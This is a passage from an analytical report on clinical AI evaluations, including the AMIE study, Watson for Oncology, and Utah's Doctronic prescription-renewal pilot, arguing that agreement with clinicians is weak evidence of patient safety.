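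No stops in 100 chats is also compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%, by the rule of three. And the supervisors' comments may have prevented harm. If AMIE had worked alone, the patient who needed clearer advice about when to seek emergency care might not have received it.

Eight weeks later, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's output read each patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list had included that diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who also attended their appointments, and had put it first for 55. This is impressive for a system that couldn't examine patients or see their records. But the final diagnoses weren't fully independent of AMIE, because the doctors who wrote the records could read its suggestions before seeing the patient and may have gone along with them. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, and AMIE did somewhat better on these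 patients than on the 46 whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

Reviewers also compared AMIE's plans with the doctors' plans without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but they rated the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. AMIE was at a disadvantage because the doctors could examine the patient, look up old records and read the AMIE transcript.

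The study had no comparison group of patients who went through the same process without AMIE, so it can't show whether using AMIE left patients better or worse off. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study, which matters less for a count of stopped chats than for a more subjective result.

### Who and what the trials leave out

The patients most likely to suffer from a missed emergency were largely absent from the AMIE and Kenyan trials. Staff at the Boston clinic had already decided that AMIE's patients didn't need emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant women and people with mental health complaints. The woman with the sore calf might never have reached AMIE, because a nurse could have sent her to hospital first. None of the participants needed to go to an emergency department, so the study can't show whether AMIE would have sent someone who did. The Kenyan trial excluded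 patients who needed immediate stabilisation or referral.

Even with the right patients, detecting rare harms requires very large trials. In the Kenyan trial, about 0.35% of patients died or went into hospital. If an AI tool lowered this rate by a fifth, to 0.28%, a trial of the same size would have about 16 such patients in the control group and 13 in the AI group, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 100,000 patients, the numbers would be about 175 and 140, a difference only just large enough to distinguish from chance. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations that also put the number needed at more than 100,000, and those responsible for the trial decided not to extend it. A tool that made care slightly more dangerous would be just as hard to detect.

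Two weeks is also too short to show many of the effects that matter. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a Nairobi clinical officer who heard an unusual sound in a baby's heart. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch a heart defect and says she would otherwise have sent the child home. A baby like this might seem well for months, so a 14-day trial could miss the benefit, just as it could miss the harm from an overlooked cancer.

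Clinicians' skills may change slowly too, for better or worse. In the first Penda study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and didn't fall among the others. This suggests those clinicians were learning from the tool. Agweyu and colleagues worry that relying on it for years could weaken clinicians' skills.

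By the time researchers have recruited patients, followed them and published the results, developers have usually replaced the model. The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in 2024. The trial ended in July 2025, and its results appeared almost a year later. In the AMIE study, the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 chats because replies had become too slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the study's results combine both models.

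GPT-4o's error rate is a poor guide to that of a model from late 2026, which could be far lower, but how people use the advice may change more slowly. Patients who don't know that a flight matters won't mention it unless asked, even to a better model, and clinicians can dismiss a red alert from any model. A developer who replaces the model in a tested product therefore has some evidence from the old trial about how people will use the new version, but has to measure again how often its advice is dangerous.

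## Two systems put into use on agreement figures: Watson for Oncology and Doctronic

Hospitals and regulators have already acted on agreement figures. Hospitals in Asia were using IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, when the main published evidence for it was how often it matched oncologists. Doctronic, a chatbot, began handling prescription renewals in Utah in January 2026, after its developer showed the state a study in which the chatbot matched telehealth clinicians. In both cases, the AI's output influenced the doctors' answers before researchers compared the two.

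### Watson and the tumour board in Bengaluru

Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York helped IBM program Watson. After an oncologist entered a patient's details, Watson sorted the possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended".

*IBM's Watson Achieves High Concordance in Tumor Board Test* (Hagen, 2016) describes a study of 638 breast cancer patients at the Manipal Comprehensive Cancer Center in Bengaluru, India. The researchers compared Watson's recommendations with those of the hospital's tumour board, a group of 12 to 15 oncologists who met weekly to review cases. The recommendations matched in 90% of cases. A case counted as a match if the board's treatment was in either of Watson's top two groups, not only the top one.

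Watson and the board initially agreed on about 73% of cases. The board then reviewed the cases where they disagreed and changed its decision in 63% of them, which raised agreement to 90%. In general, if doctors agree with a system on a share a of cases and then switch to its answer in a share c of the rest, the final agreement is a + c × (1 − a). Here that is 0.73 + 0.63 × 0.27, or 0.90.

The board had a good reason to reconsider cases, because some were three years old and the best treatment may have changed. Hagen also describes the study as double-blinded, so the oncologists may not have been copying Watson's answers. But the board reviewed only the disagreements, a practice the FDA advises against. If it had also reconsidered the 73% of cases where it had agreed with Watson, it might have ended up disagreeing on some of them.

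Agreement was nearly 80% for cancers that hadn't spread but 45% for those that had. (These figures probably come from before the second review, since no mix of 80% and 45% can average 90%.) S.P. Somashekhar, who led the study, said Watson tended to be conservative when a cancer had spread, while the doctors were more likely to choose aggressive chemotherapy. He also said the study wasn't designed to show whose recommendations were better, so neither the 45% nor the 90% shows how often Watson was wrong or whether it was safe.

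Results elsewhere varied even more. Two earlier tests against Memorial Sloan Kettering's own oncologists found 90% and 50% agreement. Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Study Between IBM Watson for Oncology and Clinical Practice for Patients with Cancer in China*, found 96% agreement for ovarian cancer and 12% for stomach cancer. They thought differences in the drugs used and how common the cancers were could explain much of the disagreement. An oncologist's choice of a drug that was standard in China could count as a mismatch simply because doctors in New York rarely used it. Watson's score therefore depended partly on how closely a hospital's habits resembled those of the doctors who had trained Watson.

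None of this delayed Watson's adoption. By December 2016, Manipal's hospitals had been using it for six months and doctors in Thailand for more than a year, and IBM had announced an expansion to China.

### "Unsafe and incorrect" recommendations

In July 2018, Ross and Swetlitz reported on internal IBM documents for the health news site STAT, in *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments*. The documents described several unsafe and incorrect recommendations and attributed them partly to Watson's training on a small number of hypothetical patients instead of real ones. In one case, Watson suggested treatment that included the drug bevacizumab for a man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause severe bleeding, and its label warned against giving it to such patients.

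Memorial Sloan Kettering said that this recommendation came from a test of the system and that no real patient had received the treatment. The report is therefore good evidence that Watson could give dangerous advice, but not that it harmed anyone. An oncologist still had to choose the treatment and would probably have noticed the bleeding, so the absence of known injuries doesn't show that Watson's advice was safe by itself.

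The Manipal study couldn't have revealed this kind of danger. Watson and the board still disagreed about roughly 64 patients, and a disagreement over a drug that could make a patient bleed to death would have counted the same as one over a slightly milder course of chemotherapy.

### The study behind Doctronic

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared Doctronic with clinicians on 500 consecutive urgent-care telehealth visits in March 2025. Each patient chatted with the AI, usually for about eight minutes, and the AI wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician then saw the patient by video and wrote a separate note. The top diagnoses matched in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans were compatible in 99.2%.

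The clinicians received the AI's note before seeing the patient and could use as much of it as they liked. The four pairs of notes printed with the study suggest that they used it a lot. In all four, the clinician's account of the patient's history says "see intake", apparently referring to what the AI had collected. In one, the clinician's plan begins "Reviewed plan of care from intake with patient", so comparing it with the AI's plan partly compares the AI's plan with itself.

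The formula from the Manipal figures indicates how much this could matter. If clinicians who would otherwise have chosen a different diagnosis adopted the AI's 30% of the time, 81% agreement would mean that only 73% would have agreed independently. At 63%, the rate at which the Manipal board changed its decisions, independent agreement would be only 49%. The real rate is unknown because every clinician in the study had the note. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend testing clinicians who haven't seen the note.

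If a clinician reads the note, questions the patient and finds nothing to change in the plan, that agreement is still some evidence for the plan, though weaker evidence than an independent opinion.

OpenAI's language model GPT-4 decided whether the notes matched, using a generous rule. A symptom and a disease that could cause it counted as the same diagnosis, and one of the examples in its instructions was "leg swelling" and "deep vein thrombosis" (a clot in a deep vein). Suppose Doctronic had told the woman with the sore calf that her leg was swollen, and the clinician had diagnosed a clot. Their diagnoses would match under this rule, even though Doctronic would have missed a clot that could kill her.

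The rules for treatment plans were lenient too. Two plans could match if one contained everything in the other plus extra items, or if only one included a test but both led to the same treatment. Doctronic's plans were long and full of conditional steps, which made a match easier. For a woman with a sore throat, Doctronic listed a strep test, a painkiller, and antibiotics if the test was positive. The clinician decided to treat her for strep without waiting for a test, and the judge called the plans compatible.

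The judge also made mistakes in the other direction. In another printed example, both notes recommended an endoscopy and daily omeprazole for a man who had trouble swallowing, but the judge marked the plans as incompatible. The same judge rated the overall similarity of the two notes at an average of 6.1 out of 10, and its instructions described scores of 4 to 6 as "moderate differences". The 99.2% therefore shows only that the plans rarely conflicted under loose rules.

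The patients weren't very ill either. Their median age was 39, none of the visits were emergencies, and sinusitis, flu and bronchitis were the most common problems. Even a perfect study of these visits would have given little information about how well Doctronic recognises a blood clot.

All eight authors own shares in Doctronic. This doesn't make their numbers wrong, but their financial interest matters more than it would if they had counted deaths, because they also wrote the rules for what qualified as a match.

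### The case for Doctronic

Hayat and colleagues state that their findings show "agreement, not accuracy". They measured agreement because the right answer in urgent care is often uncertain. They also argue that the treatment plan matters more than the name of the disease. This is reasonable, since a patient whose doctor writes "viral infection" may need the same care as one whose doctor writes "viral pharyngitis".

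Their best evidence comes from the disagreements. A physician read 97 pairs of notes in which the judge had found different top diagnoses, and preferred the AI's note in 35 cases and the clinician's in 9. In another 36, the diagnoses were really the same, and in 17 there wasn't enough information to choose. Counting the 36 as matches would raise agreement on the top diagnosis to about 88%.

One of these patients was a woman with pain in her side who had finished antibiotics for a urinary infection a week earlier. Doctronic suggested a kidney stone or a kidney infection and recommended urine tests and a scan. The clinician wrote "flank pain" and advised her to take ibuprofen and watch for fever or blood in her urine. The reviewer preferred Doctronic's note.

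Hayat and colleagues also cite a study of a different AI system, at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. The system agreed with clinicians in only 56.8% of 461 visits, but experts rated its recommendations as optimal more often than the clinicians' (77.1% against 67.1%).

The review of the 97 disagreements has weaknesses. The researchers stopped trying to hide which notes came from the AI, because the reviewer could recognise its style after a few pairs. The AI's notes were also longer and more specific, and a clinician who learned something important on the video call but didn't write it down would have looked worse than the AI. The reviewer didn't check the cases in which the diagnoses matched, so if the AI wrongly suggested sinusitis and the clinician accepted it, the case counted as a success.

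### From urgent care to prescription renewals

In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic cited the 81% and 99.2% figures, said they show "comparable clinical decision-making to human providers", and included a copy of the study. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the results convinced the company's founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely, and they impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

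But renewing a prescription is different from diagnosing a new illness. The diagnosis is usually known, and the doctor has to work out whether anything has changed that makes the drug unsafe or useless. A system could be excellent at recognising sinusitis and still fail to ask about a new kidney problem. Even a better-designed urgent-care study would therefore have been limited evidence for the pilot.

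The proposal is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. It allows the AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

Suppose the woman with the sore calf did have a clot, and her doctor prescribed apixaban, a blood thinner on the list. When her prescription runs out, she can prove her identity online and photograph the pill bottle. The AI checks a prescription database and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. It then recommends a renewal or refers her to a physician.

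The agreement reduces the amount of checking by physicians in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals, each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company would check only 10% of cases. If that is now the plan, physicians will stop checking most renewals 1,000 patients earlier than they would under the agreement.

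Agreement with physicians is one of the benchmarks in every phase, but the contract doesn't set a minimum level of agreement. Doctronic has to report any harm to a patient that it becomes aware of. This is weaker than requiring it to ask patients whether they were harmed, because a patient who has a bad reaction may go to hospital without telling the company.

### How 91% becomes 97%

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as lab results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

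Only those 9% went to a second physician, who approved about two-thirds. Out of 100 recommendations, the first physician approved 91 and the second another 6, which gives the 97% the state also reported. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) says that "at least one of two physicians agreed" in 97% of cases and calls the results very reasonable. The wording is accurate, but a reader could easily assume that two physicians checked every case.

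A second opinion on the 91 approvals would probably have lowered the figure. In every 100 recommendations, the first physician questioned 6 that the second approved. If the two are equally strict, the second should question about 6 that the first approved, leaving about 85 that both approve. The agreement rate for the same recommendations can therefore be 97% if one approval is enough, 91% if only the first physician counts, or about 85% if both have to approve.

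On this estimate, the physicians would agree with each other about 88% of the time, because they would both approve 85 recommendations and both question 3. This fits a claim in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. The result is good for Doctronic, but it is easier to achieve than it sounds, because all of these recommendations are to renew, which is also the physicians' most common answer.

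The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a physician. Physicians judged 69% of these referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious. The state welcomed the caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a physician who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals.

Tuning the AI could raise its agreement score while making it more dangerous. At the reported rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of 1,000 requests, and the first physician would question 65 of those renewals. It would pass the other 280 requests to a physician, though 87 of them wouldn't need a physician's review. Suppose the company adjusts the AI so that it approves those 87 but also a tenth of the 193 that do need review. Overall agreement would rise from about 85% to 92%, while questionable renewals would rise from 65 to 84.

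Neither physician would approve about 22 of the 720 renewals. In phase three, a monthly check of 5% to 10% of renewals would catch one or two of those 22, after the pharmacy had received the prescription. Many of the 22 patients would probably be fine, since a physician who wants a recent blood test hasn't shown that the drug is harmful. But nobody can tell which patients are at risk without the missing information.

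### Information the reviewers don't have

The physicians who produced these figures worked with Doctronic, and they judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. This makes their judgments less independent than they seem, even if they ignored the AI's recommendation. Suppose the woman on apixaban has internal bleeding, and the AI doesn't ask whether her stools have turned black, which can be a sign of it. The physician reads a record with no mention of bleeding and approves the renewal. The AI and the physician agree, and the woman keeps taking a drug that makes the bleeding worse.

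The telehealth study had the same problem, although there the clinician could at least talk to the patient. To provide an independent reference, a physician would have to question the patient separately, or read her full medical record, before seeing what the AI had written.

In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state's AI office lists information the AI may lack without a patient's full record, including lab results, blood pressure readings, a recent pregnancy, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, and a hospital note that a doctor had stopped the drug. The office points out that many ordinary renewals rely on no more information than Doctronic has. Clinics often approve requests from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can give some emergency refills without contacting a doctor.

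That comparison is fair to Doctronic, but the office concedes it isn't a complete defence. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine her. Full records also matter most for long-term illnesses, the kind the pilot covers.

The office still decided against requiring access to full records. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and that it record the reason if they refuse. The office cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. Going without a drug can also be dangerous. If the woman stops taking apixaban because she can't get an appointment, she could have another clot.

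The memo also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. For apixaban, it proposes questions about bleeding before every renewal, current lab results, and a physician visit after about 90 days. The memo describes the list as already excluding drugs that need routine lab monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with the proposal to require current lab results for apixaban.

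Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised the concerns about these drugs. They could identify the risks by reading the list, without any data on how often the AI agreed with physicians. An overall agreement rate would probably not reveal these risks, because a drug that few patients take barely affects the rate.

### The medical board's call for suspension

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter on 20 April asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They said the board had learned of the pilot only after patients could use it. They also objected to treating renewals as routine paperwork. They argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works, and that patients who keep renewing without these checks can stay on a poor treatment for years.

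The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch and the plan included many of their suggestions. They also said the pilot was already operating safely because a physician was approving every renewal. They invited the board to examine future data, "specifically looking at AI-to-physician concordance rates and escalation metrics".

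The state's argument is strong for phase one, when the pilot resembles a doctor using software to prepare a decision. It doesn't address the board's worry about later phases, when most renewals will go out without a physician's approval. In a May letter, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) warned that human review would then become "episodic rather than continuous". The American College of Physicians (2026) also wrote to the board in June, asking it to press for strong safeguards.

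Agreement rates can't settle the board's objection either. Suppose a physician and the AI correctly agree that a patient's blood pressure drug is still suitable, and both renew it. The patient may still lose out if the old system would have brought her into a clinic, where someone would have noticed she was overdue for a cancer screening. Mello (2026) raises this concern in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, noting that physicians use expiring prescriptions to get patients to come in. Utah could test this by comparing how often patients receive preventive care in the pilot with how often similar patients receive it outside the pilot.

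Relations between the state and the board have since improved. They have set up a joint working group, and the state has asked the board to help assess about 40 proposals for new pilots.

### Safety reports and the pilot in late 2026

About three months after the launch, the state said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Its status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, also says that Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as none to "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the state concluded that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users much less likely. The state did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot was helping patients.

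The lack of serious incidents is reassuring about the pilot as a whole, but it is little evidence about the AI working alone, because a physician had to approve every renewal. The numbers are also small, and by the rule of three, even 250 patients without serious harm would be compatible with a true rate of up to 1.2%. Some harms would take longer than three months to appear, and a patient whose kidneys slowly got worse might never connect the decline with a renewal.

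When Mello wrote in March, there were no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one, and its slides list Mello among its healthcare AI advisers. The state has also removed one drug from the list and had Doctronic change its terms to clarify who is liable. The terms had said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", a clause the AI office wanted deleted.

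The pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began, according to Fierce Healthcare. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Utah expanded its programme in October. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes projects ranging from prescription renewals to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists Doctronic as one of four pilots and says that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. Doctronic's original agreement ran for a year from late October 2025 and could be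 extended once, for up to another year.

Outside evaluators have less reason than Doctronic to want a high score, but if they work from the AI's records of its conversations, they will miss the same facts that the company's physicians miss. To find out whether the AI overlooked a bleeding patient, they would have to contact some of the patients whose renewals it approved, or check their hospital records.

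## Comparisons with drugs, surgeons, licensing exams and aircraft

Defenders of medical AI often compare it with surgeons' judgement and some common drugs, which patients already trust although nobody can fully explain them. Others compare it with newly qualified doctors or aircraft. People have good reason to trust most of these because someone has recorded what happened to earlier patients or passengers, but an agreement study provides no such record.

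### A surgeon who can't explain

In 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, asked people on Twitter to imagine having cancer and choosing between an AI surgeon that can't explain how it works but has a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

He had made a related point about radiologists in the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*. He wrote a "2" on paper and asked what made it a two. Whatever features people name, he can draw another two that lacks them and that everyone still recognises. He argued that radiologists also reach judgements without knowing exactly how. Licensing boards don't inspect doctors' brains, so it can seem unfair to insist on inspecting the software.

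*AI in Cardiac Imaging* accepts that the brain is a black box but notes that a patient can question a doctor about a decision. Patients can question a chatbot too, but neither the doctor's answer nor the chatbot's is a reliable record of how the decision was made. People invent reasons afterwards, and models' explanations often leave out what influenced their answers.

If both cure rates came from similar patients, choosing the AI surgeon would be sensible. Few people would give up a 10-point better chance of a cure to hear an explanation. But overall cure rates can mislead when the patients differ. Suppose two-thirds of the human surgeon's patients have early cancer, and the surgeon cures 95% of those and 50% of the rest, or 80% overall. An AI that operated only on early cancers and cured 90% would have the better overall rate, but a patient with early cancer would be better off with the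 human.

Hinton's example assumes known cure rates, which an agreement study doesn't measure. Suppose the human surgeon cures 80% of patients, and researchers know only that the AI chose the same operation as the surgeon for 90% of them. Even if the same operation always had the same result whoever performed it, the AI's cure rate could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, so the patient couldn't tell whether the AI was better or worse than the surgeon.

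### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The cardiologist Eric Topol and the philosopher Alex John London both made a similar argument about drugs in 2019, according to *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it helps. London concluded that preferring simpler AI models to more accurate ones, without evidence of some other benefit to patients, is a "lethal prejudice".

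The history of breast cancer surgery gives good reason to distrust plausible explanations. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible because they believed this would stop the cancer returning. Clinical trials showed that they were wrong, but only after many women had had unnecessarily drastic surgery.

The comparison with drugs is a good argument against the view that doctors should never use a system they can't explain. It doesn't justify relying on agreement studies, though, because doctors can use a drug without knowing its mechanism only when there is good evidence of what it does to patients. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although each looked promising enough for a company to fund. London himself wanted regulators to limit each AI system to tasks on which it had proved accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He also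 wanted trials that compared AI with standard care and measured outcomes that matter to patients.

Some proponents want less testing than this. David Naylor, a physician who worked with Hinton on two articles about AI in medicine, told the University of Toronto that most medical AI tools are diagnostic tests or risk scores and are "not reasonably subject to the same type of testing" as drugs. He still wanted developers to validate them and assess their impact. Many diagnostic tests do reach patients without a randomised trial. But a blood test gives a doctor a number, while a chatbot may tell the woman with the sore calf to stay at home, which is closer to a treatment decision.

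Even a good trial may be weaker evidence about an AI system than about a drug. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, quote an objection that drug trial results usually carry over to other hospitals better than AI results do. One system for detecting eye disease had outperformed specialists during its development, but at a hospital in Thailand it couldn't grade many of the photographs because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen reply that this is a problem with the system and its training data, and that an explanation for each answer wouldn't fix it. That seems right, but hospitals would still have to test the system locally.

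A drug also stays the same after its trial. Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, argues that the comparison fails here because some AI systems keep learning from new data after approval. Even a system that doesn't keep learning may search databases that change. A drug's effects can change too, as when bacteria evolve resistance to an antibiotic. But a developer can alter a chatbot across a whole country almost overnight, which isn't possible with a drug's molecule.

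Hatherley and colleagues also object that greater accuracy doesn't guarantee better results for patients, because doctors may ignore a system they don't understand. Suppose doctors are right 70% of the time alone. If they follow a black-box system that is right 90% of the time in only half of cases, they will be right 80% of the time. If they follow a more understandable system that is right 85% of the time in nine cases out of ten, they will be right 83.5% of the time. (Both figures assume that doctors are no better than chance at choosing when to follow the advice.)

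The figures are made up, but they show how a less accurate system could help more. But explanations can also persuade a doctor to follow bad advice, so developers would have to test whether they improve doctors' decisions. An agreement study of the software alone can't show this.

*Black-box assisted medical decisions* would allow doctors to use an unexplained system when they can confirm its answer independently, as a writer can check a correction from a spelling checker. An ultrasound can confirm a clot that the AI flags, but if the AI's answer is that the patient doesn't need a scan, ordering one to check gives up the benefit of the advice.

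### Passing the exam

Doctronic's homepage called its product "your private and personal AI doctor", according to Managed Healthcare Executive. Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen objected that the product is software and not a licensed physician. Several proposals would give AI its own licence.

The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), a US think tank's draft for lawmakers, compares AI with nurse practitioners and physician assistants. It says these professions advanced through "supervised practice and continuous improvement" and that AI can do the same. This is a better comparison than one based on exams alone, because passing a written test is not enough to let a medical student practise independently.

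An exam tests a small part of what a doctor needs to know. This works reasonably well for people because examiners can presume that candidates have other abilities. Someone who can explain how clots form can almost certainly notice that a patient is struggling to breathe, ask whether she has travelled, and realise when her story doesn't make sense. Senior doctors can spot the exceptions during the years of supervised practice that follow. A language model can have the knowledge needed to pass an exam without having these other abilities.

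Sivanathan and colleagues describe results from 1,000 simulated consultations about headaches. With the complete history, models identified the correct diagnosis 97.5% of the time. With only 20% of the information, they should have recognised much more often that they couldn't yet decide, but the rate at which they did so rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. A licensing exam wouldn't detect this weakness, because its questions contain the facts needed to answer them.

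Sivanathan and colleagues say that a licensing score "points the wrong way" when people use it to judge whether AI can assess patients alone. That goes too far, since a system that failed the exam would be an even worse choice. If a system that passes can't interview patients systematically, that ability may also be fairly easy to add. In a randomised study they cite of 13,917 people, AI agents that conducted a systematic interview before diagnosing did better than agents that let the user lead the conversation. But two systems could have the same exam score even if only one conducted such an interview.

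Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, propose licensing AI in stages. US regulators have cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks such as reading one kind of scan, and this process suits a general chatbot badly. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out how the proposed stages correspond to a clinician's career:

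| Stage | Clinician | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Before the licence | Degree, national exams and supervised training | Tests of set skills, then a supervised pilot at an approved centre |
| Scope | Permitted services and degree of independence | Permitted functions, patients and degree of independence |
| At each hospital | Hospital grants and can suspend privileges | Hospital checks the system locally and can switch it off |
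| Afterwards | Continuing education and periodic assessment | Yearly retesting and reports on clinical performance |
| Discipline | Fines, retraining, or loss of licence | Probation, required fixes, or loss of licence |

In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman describes a later proposal, made with Wachter and Emanuel, that would require an AI to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US licensing exam. The AI would then treat a set number of patients under supervision before receiving a limited licence, renewable every year or two.

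The exam requirement would exclude few leading models, because the best ones already outscore human experts on MedQA's exam-style questions. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, says that passing a board-style exam is "no longer a meaningful benchmark" and wants tests for problems such as made-up facts and excessive agreement with the user. He compares Utah's approach to medicine before the Flexner Report of 1910, which exposed the uneven quality of medical schools and led to common standards.

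The supervised stage would therefore have to provide most of the evidence of safety. If supervisors read only what the AI had gathered, as in Utah, this stage would be another agreement study. Some supervisors would have to question patients independently, and someone would have to find out what happened to those patients.

A probation period that is long enough for a doctor may also be too short for software. After 1,000 supervised patients without severe harm, the true rate of severe harm could still be as high as about 0.3%. A newly qualified doctor might see a few thousand patients a year, but a licensed model might see a million, and a rate of 0.3% would mean severe harm to 3,000 of them. A staged licence could limit how many patients the system sees until there is more evidence, but neither proposal, as Penn LDI describes it, includes such a limit.

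### Aircraft and driverless cars

Defenders of medical AI can reasonably ask why patients should demand more than airline passengers, who trust autopilots they couldn't explain. Critics can answer that nobody certifies an autopilot merely because it usually moves the controls as a pilot would.

Aviation regulators generally expect a failure that could bring down an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini explained in 1993 that software testing can't establish failure rates nearly this low. Engineers therefore also rely on the aircraft's design and on learning from incidents once it is flying.

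The calculation for cars is less extreme but still discouraging. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

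Common harms take much less driving to measure than rare ones. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compared the taxis' crashes over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers and found that the taxis had far fewer crashes that caused injuries. They judged the taxis by their crashes rather than by how often they steered as a person would.

Researchers have also run something like an agreement study on software that steers a car. Codevilla and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how closely the software's steering matched recorded driving, then let it drive in a simulator. Two models could match the recordings equally well but differ greatly in how well they drove. A small steering error changes the camera's next view, so errors can build up, which a comparison with recordings can't show. Similarly,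 if a chatbot doesn't ask the woman about her flight, every later reply depends on an incomplete story. But Codevilla and colleagues also found that choosing better recordings and measures made the comparison considerably more informative, so better agreement studies might predict safety better.

Aircraft designers use redundancy so that one failure doesn't cause a disaster. If two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software that could push the plane's nose down relied on one sensor at a time, which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

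A nurse who checks an AI's advice is meant to provide redundancy of this kind. Suppose the AI and the nurse each miss 5% of blood clots. If their mistakes are independent, they will both miss the same 25 clots in every 10,000. If the nurse misses half of the clots the AI misses, perhaps because she has read its reassuring summary, they will both miss the same 250. The AI's agreement with nurses doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth, because an AI and a nurse who usually agree may still make either different mistakes or the same ones.

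Some evidence suggests that clinicians don't reliably catch bad advice. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study in 16 Kenyan clinics where AI advice followed local guidelines in 99% of cases but included a harmful recommendation in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59% of those cases, or nearly 5% of all visits. A later review found that no patient had suffered as a result.

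Airlines and regulators also learn from accidents that almost happened. Since 1976, US pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. The American College of Physicians wants a similar system for AI prescribing that covers near misses as well as harm. The college told Utah's medical board that rates of agreement with clinicians alone don't show that the AI is safe to use independently.

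ChatGPT handles 30,000 health conversations in just over a minute, which would be enough to test for a severe harm rate of 1 in 10,000 if anyone knew what happened to the users afterwards. Harm from a chatbot's advice can be much harder to detect than a plane crash. If the woman with the sore calf rests at home and dies of a clot a week later, her family and her doctor may never learn that she had asked a chatbot.

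### When a good sign misleads

Medical researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, because it is easier to observe than the outcome they care about, such as a stroke. Good surrogates save years of research, but a bad one once led doctors to give heart patients drugs that killed some of them.

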